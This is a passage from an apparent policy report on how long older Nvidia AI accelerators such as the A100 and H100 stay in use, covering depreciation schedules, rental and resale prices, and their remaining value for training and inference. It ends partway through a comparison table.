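Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the hardware over four to six years because that is how long they have seen it last and stay in use, National Law Review reports. On an earnings call the same month, its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that A100s shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilization. The oldest were actually about five and a half years old, which is still nearly twice the top of Burry's range. Kress did not say how many of the early A100s were still running or what they earned.

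CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told CNBC that all of the company's A100s were booked. He also said that when the contract on a batch of H100s ended, CoreWeave rented them out again at 95% of the original price. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein concluded that owners could run GPUs profitably for about six years, because running an old GPU costs little compared with the rent it brings in. They therefore considered most large companies' depreciation schedules reasonable.

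Almost everyone in this dispute had money at stake. Burry was betting against AI companies. In autumn 2026 he still held options that would gain value if Nvidia's shares fell, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia, AI Infrastructure Expansion Mirroring 1960s Computer Leasing Bubble*. Morrow owned no technology shares and stood to benefit if their prices dropped. On the other side, Nvidia can charge more for a chip that buyers expect to use for six years than for one they expect to use for three. CoreWeave had borrowed heavily to buy GPUs, and its lenders need those GPUs to keep earning revenue. Bernstein was recommending Nvidia's shares to its clients. SiliconANGLE, which expects the large clouds to settle on five-year depreciation schedules, discloses that many of the companies it writes about sponsor its programmes or are clients of its research firm.

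None of this makes the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to prefer evidence that the speaker could not easily choose. Intrator's 95% refers to one batch that he selected, whereas resale prices are harder to select. National Law Review cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that H100 systems were selling for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. At that point, a six-year schedule leaves half the original cost in the accounts, and a three-year schedule leaves nothing. If the price of new units had not moved much, resale prices in late 2025 implied a life somewhat shorter than six years but much longer than three.

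Zeoli accepts that six years is not too long to depreciate a GPU but argues that it earns most of its money early, so recording equal expense each year still understates the expense at the start. American rules would allow companies to record more of the cost in the early years. This view supports both Burry's claim that current profits look too good and Nvidia's claim that the chips last.

By the autumn of 2026 the two sides had moved further apart. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Berlin that the cycle people had thought lasted four years was probably eight years or more, according to Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore*. Burry said that the chart behind an Nvidia slide on how well its chips hold their value came from a model of future rents over an assumed eight-year life, not from prices second-hand buyers had paid. He accepted that rents for older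 chips had recently held up or risen, but attributed this to shortages of memory and power that he said would end.

That reply narrows the disagreement to a forecast about prices. Burry predicts that A100s and H100s will earn much less once the shortages ease, and he expects large write-offs around 2028 or 2029. He does not claim that the chips have stopped working or that they earn nothing today, and they could still be running well if his forecast comes true.

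### What a schedule can tell a governance analyst

The published useful lives cover broad classes of equipment, not accelerators alone. Microsoft gives one range for servers and network equipment together. According to edgar.tools (2026), Alphabet describes about 60% of its technical infrastructure as "servers and network equipment", with no separate line for GPUs or TPUs. Cooper adds that American accounting rules, unlike international ones, do not require companies to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately. The closest figure for GPUs comes from Microsoft. Computer Weekly reports that the company sees a six-year useful life for both the servers and the GPUs in its data centers, and that it sells GPU contracts for the GPU's whole useful life. If so, customers have committed to many of its chips for about six years.

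A depreciation schedule also reflects only the first owner's plans. A company that intends to sell its servers after three years should subtract the expected resale value from their cost and depreciate only the remainder. If it buys $1 billion of servers and expects to resell them for $400 million, it records $600 million of depreciation over three years, or $200 million a year, the same annual expense as on a five-year schedule with no resale value. An analyst who saw the three-year life might think the chips would be nearly unusable by then, even though their owner expects another buyer to want them.

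A company can keep using a chip after fully depreciating it. *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying of the company's GPUs after they are fully depreciated, "we're probably still going to be using them for a while". By then, the owner's remaining costs are mostly those of running the chip, and the original purchase price should not affect whether it switches the chip off.

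Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, warns investors that old chips still working does not prove the accounting right. A chip can run for eight years and still have been a poor investment, or have lost most of its value in the first three. Depreciation schedules also don't show how long chips remain usable. If auditors forced every large company onto a three-year schedule tomorrow, reported profits would fall by tens of billions of dollars a year, but the world's computing power would not change.

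According to SiliconANGLE, the three largest clouds used three- or four-year depreciation schedules in 2017, the year Google began renting out the P100. An analyst who took the schedule as the chip's end date would have expected the P100 to disappear by about 2021, five years before Google withdrew it. The clouds have since lengthened their schedules, so the same gap may not recur. But the error matters for governance because the schedule underestimated how long the chip would remain available.

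The start of a depreciation schedule can also mislead, because companies begin to depreciate each purchase when they put it into service, whatever the age of the design. Burry counts more than $400 billion of unfinished construction, possibly including chips waiting in warehouses, that the five largest companies have not begun to depreciate. A new H200 installed in December 2026 would reach zero on a six-year schedule in December 2032, almost 11 years after Nvidia launched the Hopper generation. Even on Burry's three-year schedule, it would reach zero in December 2029, nearly eight years after launch.

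Depreciation schedules are some evidence of where chips will be. A company that sets a useful life too long eventually has to record a loss or a higher expense and explain it to investors, so it has some reason to be realistic. Five to six years is therefore a fair guide to how long the largest owners mean to keep a typical server. During that time, a government knows roughly who has the chips and can ask about them. A shortened life or an early-retirement charge like Amazon's suggests that equipment may be leaving those owners sooner, but the dollar amount doesn't show whether it was scrapped or sold.

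Burry draws a parallel with the late 1960s, when leasing companies bought IBM computers and depreciated them over eight years, while IBM itself used four. IBM then launched its next series, the System/370, rents collapsed, and by 1970 the leasing companies' shares had fallen by about 80%. The companies failed even though their computers still worked. If Burry is right and GPU rents collapse in a similar way, many old accelerators would go up for sale at prices that new buyers could afford. For an ungoverned generation, that could be the most worrying period, and it would begin when a pessimistic investor would consider the chips' useful life over.

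Burry's two to three years is a claim about how long the chips repay their buyers, and the companies' six years is a plan for how long they will keep them. A chip can outlast both, so neither figure marks when a generation stops mattering. How long a chip runs depends on what each hour of its work earns and what that hour costs in power and space, and depreciation schedules don't include those amounts.

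## When does it stop paying to run an old accelerator?

An accelerator's economic life is the period when running it earns more than it costs. That cost includes what its power and space could otherwise earn, but not what the owner paid for the accelerator.

An owner can apply two tests. Under the cash test, a chip stays on while an hour of its work is worth more than the cash cost of that hour, which covers electricity, cooling, space, repairs and staff. The slot test applies only where power or space is scarce. There, the old chips must also earn more than newer chips would in the same place, after paying for the newer chips. For a fixed supply of power, the owner keeps the old chips if

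N_old × (rent_old − running cost_old) > N_new × (rent_new − running cost_new − purchase cost_new)

where N is the number of chips the supply can support and all the amounts are per chip per hour. If the owner can sell the old chips, that money counts in favour of replacing them.

### The cash test on an A100

An A100 that rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run earns its owner $0.62 to $1.18 an hour after running costs. That is about $5,400 to $10,300 a year if it is always rented. Rents would have to fall by 61% to 75% before the owner lost money by leaving it on. Even at the lower rent, it covers its running costs if it is rented 40% of the time.

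Electricity accounts for only about a fifth of the $0.40. Nvidia's eight-GPU A100 server draws at most 6.5 kilowatts, or about 0.8 kilowatts per GPU. Including cooling, each GPU's electricity costs 8 or 9 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The rest pays for space, networking, repairs and staff. An owner who already has spare space and engineers on staff avoids much of that cost, and might keep an A100 running for work worth only 10 or 15 cents an hour.

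Buyers of used chips make the same calculation. Hashrate Index, a site that tracks computing hardware, puts used A100s at roughly $7,800 to $18,900, depending on model and condition. At the margins above, the cheapest would pay for itself in nine to 17 months and the most expensive in about two to three and a half years. Anyone paying the top price must expect the chip to keep earning for several more years. CoreWeave has reported an A100 contract that runs to 2029, nine years after Nvidia launched the chip. The contract is better evidence than an executive's forecast because the customer has committed money, but it doesn't show how the typical A100 will be used by then.

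### The slot test on one megawatt

Suppose an owner has one megawatt of power and can use it for either Hopper or Blackwell systems. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 Blackwell GB300s, or 480 per megawatt. Nvidia lists a maximum power draw of 10.2 kilowatts for its server with eight Hopper H100s. With another 10% for networking and storage, each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so a megawatt supports roughly 700.

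A GB300's GPU can perform about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. A megawatt of Blackwell GPUs provides about 1,200 H100e, 70% more than the 700 H100e from a megawatt of Hopper GPUs.

That difference has little effect on the electricity bill. An H100e-hour uses about 11 cents of electricity on Hopper and 7 cents on Blackwell, while an H100 rents for almost $3 an hour. It isn't worth scrapping a working H100 to save four cents an hour. Efficiency becomes a reason to retire old chips when the power supply is full, because each one then uses power that could run a more efficient chip.

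Whether replacement pays then depends on how much more rent new accelerators earn than old ones. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives rental prices for 28 November of $2.95 an hour for an H100 and $10.85 for a B300, which has the same GPU as the GB300. Running costs roughly cancel out because a megawatt of either costs about the same to run. According to Multiplayer.it, Huang has said that a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $50 billion, or $50 million per megawatt. Recovering that over five years with a 12% return takes about $1,600 an hour per megawatt.

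The table compares the two options at EconoTimes's prices and at the list prices that Nebius, a neocloud, has charged since 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* lists the Nebius prices as $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $9.50 for a B300. The table's figures are in dollars per hour for the whole megawatt and assume customers rent every chip.

| Prices | Rent from 700 H100s | Rent from 480 B300s | B300 rent after purchase cost |
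|---|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes, November 2026 | 2,070 | 5,210 | 3,610 |
| Nebius list, October 2026 | 3,150 | 4,560 | 2,960 |

Replacing the H100s is clearly better for the owner at EconoTimes's prices, while keeping them is slightly better at Nebius's. On these assumptions, replacement pays if a B300 rents for more than about 1.46 times the H100's rent plus $3.30. Both rows are uncertain, because EconoTimes does not name the index behind its figures and Nebius's are list prices, which may differ from what customers pay.

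Resale value probably settles the close case. At Nebius's prices, replacing an H100 pays if the owner can sell it for more than about $8,000, and even the cheapest used A100s sell for nearly that much. An owner who is short of power and can get Blackwell chips therefore has good reason to replace Hopper. But the H100 is worth $8,000 only because someone else has a place to run it. In a market like this one, a chip that fails the slot test is usually sold to another owner, so the world's ungoverned stock stays the same size.

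In the spring of 2026, many Hopper owners kept their chips anyway. SemiAnalysis found that most providers had no Hopper capacity coming off contract. Customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier, some until 2028. The slot test matters only to owners who can get a replacement, and new Blackwell systems took months to arrive. Customers had already booked all the capacity due before about September.

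### What an hour on an H100 has cost

H100 rents fell for about two years and then rose, but how far depends on which prices are used. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes two useful price series. The composite index combines prices from many clouds, with more weight on the largest. The one-year contract range covers the middle half of prices reported in a survey of companies that buy and sell computing.

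| Period | Composite index | One-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Last quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

The middle of the contract range fell from about $3 in late 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose almost 40% to $2.35 by March. The composite index fell much further and did not recover. SemiAnalysis explains that clouds change their hourly rental prices only occasionally, so when demand jumps, the chips sell out before the price moves. Hourly H100s had sold out by February. Most rental business is on longer contracts, so the contract range is the better guide to what an H100 earns its owner.

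Later figures come from different indexes, but most show rents rising. World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* cites data from Silicon Data, which tracks GPU prices, showing that H100 rents rose from just under $2 at the start of 2026 to nearly $3 in August. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed neocloud rentals stood at $2.74 on 16 October, up 4.6% in a month. The median advertised price that week was $3.53, based on only 36 listings. The late-November figure used above, $2.95, was up 2.1% in a week.

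Rents rose in China too. One cloud company cited by TrendForce said the monthly rent for an H100 server, including rack costs, went from 50,000–60,000 yuan to 80,000–90,000 by the spring. In October, Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reported that a provider in east China was asking 84,000 yuan a month per server for 128 servers on a five-year lease, or roughly $2 per GPU-hour. Nobody had signed yet, but a provider that offers such a lease expects to find customers for H100s until late 2031, more than nine years after Nvidia launched them.

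Rents rose more for newer chips than for older ones. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took from Ornn Data, another price tracker. Since January, rents had risen 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, and the six-year-old A100 also rented for more than at the start of the year. An H100 therefore passed the cash test more easily in late 2026 than a year before, but the slot test had become harder to pass. The H200, for example, needs about the same power as an H100 but rented for more than twice as much at EconoTimes's November prices.

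### Resale prices and the people quoting them

Resale prices have also held up. According to Multiplayer.it, Silicon Data found that used A100s and H100s were worth far more than straight-line depreciation over three or five years would imply, and that B200s were selling for 158% of their original price. TrendForce reports that an H200 system bought for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 was worth 3 million after more than a year of use. But in late 2025, used H100 systems were selling for less than half the price of new ones. According to Hashrate Index, used H100 prices are volatile, and went from $50,000 at the height of an earlier shortage to steep discounts as supply grew. A chip's used price therefore reflects how scarce computing is that month as much as how many years the chip has left.

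Feeley reports that Zuckerberg, on a podcast released on 12 October 2026, said even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier because of the shortage of computing. The contract prices support his claim that the value rose. Meta owns one of the largest fleets of Nvidia chips in the world, so he has an interest in people believing it.

One-year H100 contracts fell from $2.70 to $3.40 in the first half of 2023 to between $2.10 and $2.70 in April 2026, and the composite index was less than half its 2023 level. Rents were higher in late November, but they only matched the early contracts. According to Multiplayer.it, Elon Musk said on SpaceX's third-quarter earnings call that H100s were renting for more than when they were new, but this was not true of the market as a whole. SpaceX rents out its own computing on short contracts so that it can renew them at higher prices.

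In March 2025, Huang said that once Blackwell shipped in volume "you couldn't even give Hoppers away", SemiAnalysis reported. Hundreds of GPU clouds were then competing for much the same customers, and SemiAnalysis called it a buyers' market. But by October 2026 he was making his Berlin forecast of eight years or more, arguing that Nvidia keeps improving its software throughout a chip's life and that an owner can always find another user for the chip.

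The software argument has some merit. Alpine Macro, a research firm cited in Fortune (2025), says software written for new chips can also improve performance on the A100. But Nvidia's software was also improving in March 2025, and the main change between the two remarks was in demand. Both remarks also helped sell the newest chips, the first by giving Hopper owners a reason to upgrade and the second by assuring Blackwell buyers that their purchase would keep its value.

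### Why rents turned, and what would turn them back

Before late 2025, most of the industry expected Blackwell to push Hopper rents down, because it makes computing much cheaper. SemiAnalysis describes three causes of the reversal. First, use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, grew quickly in late 2025 and took up spare Hopper capacity. Second, memory prices soared. SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two common types of memory in the first quarter of 2026 to be about four and five times what they were a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or cancelled new clusters. Third, at about the same time, AI agents that write software and carry out long tasks began using far more computing. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about three months.

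The AI laboratories made the shortage worse for everyone else by renewing their contracts for H100 and H200 clusters while they waited for Blackwell, so those chips never came back onto the market. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest here, since it sells price data and helps laboratories find GPUs to rent, but CoreWeave's August results fit SemiAnalysis's account. Fortune (2026) reports that Intrator called CoreWeave's near-term capacity "effectively sold out" and that the company's backlog of signed but unbilled business had more than tripled in a year to $104.2 billion.

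SemiAnalysis named three things to watch: how much capacity new GB300 clusters add during 2026, whether shortages of advanced chips and memory get worse, and whether the laboratories' revenue keeps growing. If new supply overtakes demand, the laboratories will no longer need their Hopper clusters, and many H100s could reach the market at once. Fixed contracts would hold rents up for a while if the market fell, just as they were keeping rents below the current market rate for customers who signed in the previous two years, according to World Journal.

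Chris Brightman, of the investment firm Research Affiliates, thinks the GPUs the largest companies are buying go obsolete quickly, according to Tully (2026). The research firm Gartner warned in October 2026 that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure could be at risk of write-downs by the end of 2030, according to Infocom. A write-down is a loss that a company records when an asset is worth less than its value in the books. Gartner calculated that data-center owners would need $8.5 trillion in total revenue by then to cover their announced spending and financing and earn a 12% return. It expects at most $3.6 trillion of AI revenue attributable to those data centers. It also predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will no longer be operating independently by 2030.

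The gap between those two revenue figures is so large that there would be losses even if Gartner were wrong by a wide margin. But its forecast, like Burry's, is about investors' returns. If an H100 earns $1 an hour, a company that borrowed to buy it might fail, but whoever takes the chip over from the lenders could still bring in more than twice its running cost.

### How far rents would have to fall

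An H100 costs perhaps $0.45 an hour to run, a little more than an A100. Even in the worst market so far, in October 2025, a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour paid nearly four times that, so owners had no reason under the cash test to switch off their H100s.

The table shows when an H100's rent would reach $0.45 if it fell steadily from $2.95 in late November 2026. Between late 2023 and October 2025, one-year contract rents fell at the 24% rate and the composite index fell at the 35% rate. The 50% rate represents a hypothetical glut.

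| Fall in rent per year | Years to reach $0.45 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 6.7 | mid-2033 |
| 35% | 4.4 | spring 2031 |
| 50% | 2.7 | summer 2029 |

These dates are roughly seven to eleven years after Nvidia launched the H100 in March 2022. An owner whose power supply is full might retire the chips sooner, because they may fail the slot test before then. The dates are too early for an owner who pays only for electricity, or whose work is worth more than the market rent. If rents halved every year, companies would also have less reason to build new capacity, which would slow the decline.

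### What the two tests imply for ungoverned chips

Market analysts do not discuss chip governance, so what follows is inference from their prices.

Ungoverned chips stay in use longer when computing is scarce than when it is plentiful. Owners keep old chips when new ones are scarce because they have nothing better to install, but they have reason to remove them when new chips are plentiful and power is scarce. Feeley argues against Zuckerberg that an operator short of power may remove a working H100. If the supply of Blackwell and Rubin chips catches up with demand before the supply of electricity does, Hopper chips could leave the large data centers within a few years, even if demand for AI stays strong. Where they went next would depend on whether anyone else had cheap power to spare.

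A failed control doesn't lower a chip's value to its owner. Neither test accounts for whether a regulator can trust the firmware, and a leaked root key makes a GPU no slower and no more expensive to run. Some customers would care, because the same leak could let an attacker tamper with machines that hold their data. A cloud company might then lose its most security-conscious clients and sell the chips or use them for less sensitive work. A buyer who wanted to avoid oversight might pay more for them. Either way, the chips would stay in use and move toward people who don't mind the broken control.

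A government that wanted such chips gone would have to make them less profitable to run, for example by taxing them or banning their rental, or pay owners to give them up. The cost of paying owners depends heavily on current rents. An H100 rented all year at $2.95 an hour, with running costs of $0.45 an hour, earns its owner about $21,900. At the October 2025 rent of $1.70, it would earn about $10,950, so buying out a year of earnings would have cost about half as much in the slump as in the shortage. The best time for a buyback is therefore a glut, when struggling owners are also most likely to sell to anyone who asks.

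## What work can older accelerators still do?

Customers paid more to rent an H100 in late 2026 than a year earlier, but the price doesn't show what they used it for. Governments worry more about a chip that can help train a leading model than one that can only run small models cheaply. Unexpectedly, Hopper has held up better in training than in running the largest models for AI agents.

### How long a generation trains frontier models

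The usual figure of four years comes from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP found that recent chip generations were used to train published frontier models for roughly four years on average. In December 2025, most recently published frontier models had been trained on Hopper, and none had been publicly linked to Blackwell, even though Blackwell had been shipping in volume for most of a year. IFP therefore expected Hopper to remain relevant to frontier training throughout 2026.

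The average is based on only a few generations, and developers announce models months after training them. It also depends on the starting date. Four years from Hopper's launch in March 2022 ended in March 2026, so IFP appears to be counting from the first large deliveries, around the end of 2022, when it says "throughout 2026".

IFP expects later generations to stay relevant for less time, because Nvidia has gone from a new generation every two or three years to roughly one a year. If laboratories drop a generation once its second successor is widely available, that happens after about four years when generations are two years apart, and after about two when they are one year apart. So far the change has been smaller than this suggests, because Nvidia still announces generations about two years apart and approaches a yearly pace only by adding refreshes such as the B300.

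Developers seldom disclose which chips trained their 2026 models. According to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), the largest developers publish less of their best work, and many papers do not name the hardware. The size of the largest data centers is indirect evidence. Epoch AI finds that the record size has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. The table lists some of the record holders and compares each with a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

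| Date | Largest site | Capacity (H100e) | 100,000 H100s as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 100,000 | 100% |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 50% |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 | 33% |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 21% |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 | 13% |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,100,000 | 9% |

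The July 2026 row is a projection, but in November Epoch AI did describe Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center.

Colossus 1 is the largest known Hopper site. In June 2025 it had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 Blackwell chips, so Hopper supplied over 70% of its computing power. That month, a little over three years after Hopper's launch, it lost the record for largest known AI site. IFP wrote in December 2025 that Hopper still powered 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters, including the top seven. But Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Atlanta site had the computing power of 370,000 H100s in October 2025, more than Colossus 1 has ever had, so IFP's list probably missed some of the newest sites.

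In 2026, the largest training runs probably used Blackwell, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, while Hopper did much of the smaller work. The laboratories were still renewing their Hopper contracts that spring. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the current user of Colossus 1 but doesn't say whether Anthropic trains models there or only runs them.

If the record grows 3.3-fold a year, a cluster that ties it on opening day has 30% of the record after one year and 9% after two. Hopper stayed at the frontier longer than any one cluster could because Nvidia kept selling it. Colossus 1, for example, doubled in size in five months by adding chips. Once sales of an ungoverned generation stop, its owners can only pool existing chips. The four-year pattern comes from generations that were on sale for much of that time, so it is probably too long for one withdrawn early because its controls had failed.

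### A training run on 100,000 H100s

Losing the record does not make a cluster useless for training. If 100,000 H100s run at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), they perform

100,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 7 × 10^26 operations.

As of July 2026, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate was xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The H100s would match it in 72 days, or in 145 days using 16-bit arithmetic, which IFP says most developers were still using in 2025. At late-November rents, 100 days on the cluster would cost about $700 million. The cluster would draw about 140 megawatts.

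Epoch AI finds that the compute used in frontier training grows about fivefold a year. If that growth continued after Grok 4, a frontier run in December 2026 would take about 5 × 10^27 operations, which would occupy the 100,000 H100s for two years. This is an extrapolation, since developers have not disclosed the size of their newest runs. If it is roughly right, a cluster that set the record in September 2024 can now repeat the best training runs of mid-2025 but not those of late 2026.

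### What old chips cost to train with

Using more old chips can make up for their lower speed, but it costs more. IFP estimates that an H200 cluster provides about 70% as much training compute per dollar as a Blackwell B300 cluster, so matching the B300 cluster's compute would cost around 50% more. IFP used median cloud rents from late 2025 to approximate relative purchase prices, then added networking and energy costs.

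The table shows what a dollar of rent bought on an eight-GPU server, calculated from IFP's figures. Arithmetic speed is in petaFLOP/s (10^15 operations a second), using 8-bit arithmetic where the chip supports it and 16-bit otherwise. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which chips can read their own memory.

| Server | Rent per hour | Arithmetic speed | Speed per dollar | Memory bandwidth | Bandwidth per dollar |
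|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | $3.76 | 1 (16-bit) | 0.27 | 9 TB/s | 2.4 |
| A100 | $11.00 | 5 (16-bit) | 0.45 | 16 TB/s | 1.5 |
| H200 | $22.58 | 16 (8-bit) | 0.71 | 38.4 TB/s | 1.7 |
| B300 | $41.24 | 36 (8-bit) | 0.87 | 64 TB/s | 1.6 |

Most of the gain since the A100 comes from the move to 8-bit arithmetic. Hopper and Blackwell run at half their 8-bit speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and an A100 gave about as much 16-bit computation per rental dollar as a B300. This is partly expected, because the rent on an old chip falls until someone finds it worth renting.

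At rental prices in late November 2026, an 8-bit operation was nearly 40% cheaper on an H100 than on a B300. At Nebius's October list prices, the operation cost about the same on both. Customers who rented the B300, a Blackwell chip, were evidently paying for something besides 8-bit speed.

Older chips suit training because arithmetic throughput usually limits training speed, and an owner can add throughput by installing more chips. IFP notes that most training also does not need very large groups of tightly linked GPUs. An owner with plenty of H100s, cheap power and patience can still do serious training. Older chips are less suited to inference on large models.

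### Why running a large model is harder on old chips

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference has two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, and arithmetic speed limits how fast it runs. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips must read the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and the KV cache (stored results for all the earlier text) from memory. They do little arithmetic on each number they read, so memory bandwidth limits the speed.

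Memory size matters too, because a large model does not fit on one chip and each user's KV cache takes up more space. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 80 gigabytes of memory for the H100, 141 for the H200 and 278 for the GB300. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older study, found that memory size and bandwidth each doubled only about every four years, while arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. Since the H100, memory size has grown much faster than that earlier trend.

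The links between chips are the third constraint, because many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, or experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Operators spread the experts over many GPUs so that each GPU reads only a small part of the model, but the GPUs must then constantly exchange tokens. Nvidia's fast link, NVLink, moves 900 gigabytes a second per GPU in each direction. It joins eight GPUs in a Hopper server and 72 in a GB200 or GB300 rack. Connections between servers typically carry 50 to 100 gigabytes a second.

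An older server can fall much further behind newer hardware when a model doesn't fit in its memory. At four bits per weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion weights take up 0.8 terabytes and Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion take up 1.4 terabytes. An eight-GPU H200 server has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so DeepSeek V4 Pro fits with some room for users' KV caches, while Kimi K3 has to be split across two servers with a slow connection between them. A GB300 rack has 20 terabytes. Nvidia reports that in a SemiAnalysis test that replays recorded coding sessions, the GB300 rack did up to 15 times as much work per megawatt as an H200 server on DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80 times as much on Kimi K3. These are the seller's best cases, but the memory sizes would lead one to expect a larger gap on Kimi K3.

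### What four-bit arithmetic adds

FP4 stores a number in four bits and FP8 in eight. Using fewer bits speeds up arithmetic and reduces the data read from memory, but increases rounding error. A GB300 performs 15,000 trillion operations a second in FP4 but only 5,000 trillion in FP8. An H200 performs 1,979 trillion in FP8 and cannot calculate in FP4.

Hopper's lack of native FP4 arithmetic is a limited disadvantage, because an H200 can store a model's weights in FP4 and compute in FP8. This halves the weight data it has to read, which relieves the main bottleneck in decode. Blackwell's extra FP4 speed helps mostly in prefill, where arithmetic is the limit.

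FP4 could put Hopper at a greater disadvantage in training. As of December 2025, IFP knew of no flagship model trained using Blackwell's extra FP4 speed. Nvidia had reported good results with FP4 training, but on a model of only 12 billion weights. OpenAI's GPT-OSS mixed FP4 with more precise formats, so its training could not use the FP4 circuits. IFP's industry contacts considered it an open question whether pure FP4 training would work for large models. If it does, an H200 cluster would provide about 20% of a B300 cluster's training compute per dollar instead of 70%, according to IFP's figures.

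IFP also cites an Epoch AI analysis, which found that new number formats took three to four years to spread in earlier cycles. Counting from Blackwell's launch, that period would end in 2027 or 2028. Hopper might then stop being a reasonable choice for training, even when chips are scarce.

### How far Blackwell is ahead in inference

In 2024 Nvidia claimed that Blackwell would run a large model up to 30 times as fast as Hopper, per GPU. IFP broke the claim into parts. Nvidia had Blackwell using FP4 and Hopper using FP8, which accounts for a factor of 2. Nvidia had also tested Hopper with poor links between servers, and better ones would recover a factor of 3.5. Finally, a Blackwell GPU costs about 2.5 times as much. Together,

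30 ÷ (2 × 3.5 × 2.5) ≈ 1.7,

which IFP describes as near parity per dollar. For slow responses to many users at once, it found no Blackwell advantage at all. For large mixture-of-experts models at ordinary commercial speeds, its contacts put the H200 at a disadvantage of 2.5 to 5 times.

The weakest step is the factor of 3.5, which depends on an owner being able to link far more than eight Hopper GPUs by NVLink. Nvidia once marketed such a system, with 256 GPUs, but no longer seems to sell it, and IFP speculates that Nvidia may have disabled the feature in firmware. IFP was also arguing that selling H200s to China would erode America's lead, which is a stronger argument if the H200 is nearly as good as Blackwell.

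Two months later SemiAnalysis published *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), which measured DeepSeek R1, a mixture-of-experts model with about 670 billion weights, on nearly a thousand GPUs. The H100 ran with the best available techniques, including separate groups of GPUs for prefill and decode. When each user received 116 tokens a second, a Blackwell GB300 in a rack produced up to 100 times as much per GPU in FP4 as the H100 did in FP8, and 65 times as much when both used FP8. Per dollar of total ownership cost, Blackwell's advantage ranged from 9.7 times at 40 tokens a second to 65 times at 116.

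The large ratios come from the highest speeds per user. An operator normally serves many users at once, which slows each user's answer but raises the chip's total output. A Hopper cluster that has to answer very fast can serve only a few users, so its output per GPU falls sharply and almost any other system compares well with it. Ordinary speeds are a fairer test. Patel and colleagues found that a typical company selling access to DeepSeek R1 delivered about 35 tokens a second per user, close to the speed at which they measured a ratio of 9.7. IFP's contacts put the commercial norm at 70 to over 200 tokens a second, where the measured ratio is much larger than IFP's 2.5 to 5.

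Patel and colleagues compared Blackwell with the H100, which has much less memory than the H200, and this widens the gap. Nvidia also lent them the GB300 racks. But others can rerun the benchmark, and SemiAnalysis had criticised the 30-fold claim in 2024 as a comparison with Hopper's worst case, then changed its view after running its own tests.

In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which uses a model instead of a test. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. Each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text already stored and about 1,000 new tokens to process. On this measure, one GB300 equals eight H200s.

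No single specification explains the GB300's eightfold advantage over the H200. The GB300 has 2.5 times the H200's FP8 speed, twice its memory and 1.7 times its bandwidth, so FP4 and the 72-GPU link presumably account for much of the rest. The same differences explain why world capacity for agentic inference has grown so much faster than 8-bit capacity. Epoch AI estimates that agentic capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. Blackwell supplied half of the world's peak 8-bit computing power but about 73% of its agentic capacity.

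The index does not account for software quality. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. The factor of eight still holds if the H200 falls short by the same proportion, but the true ratio is closer to four if the H200 performs as predicted.

| Source | Chips compared | Blackwell's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | GB200 and Hopper | up to 30 times per GPU |
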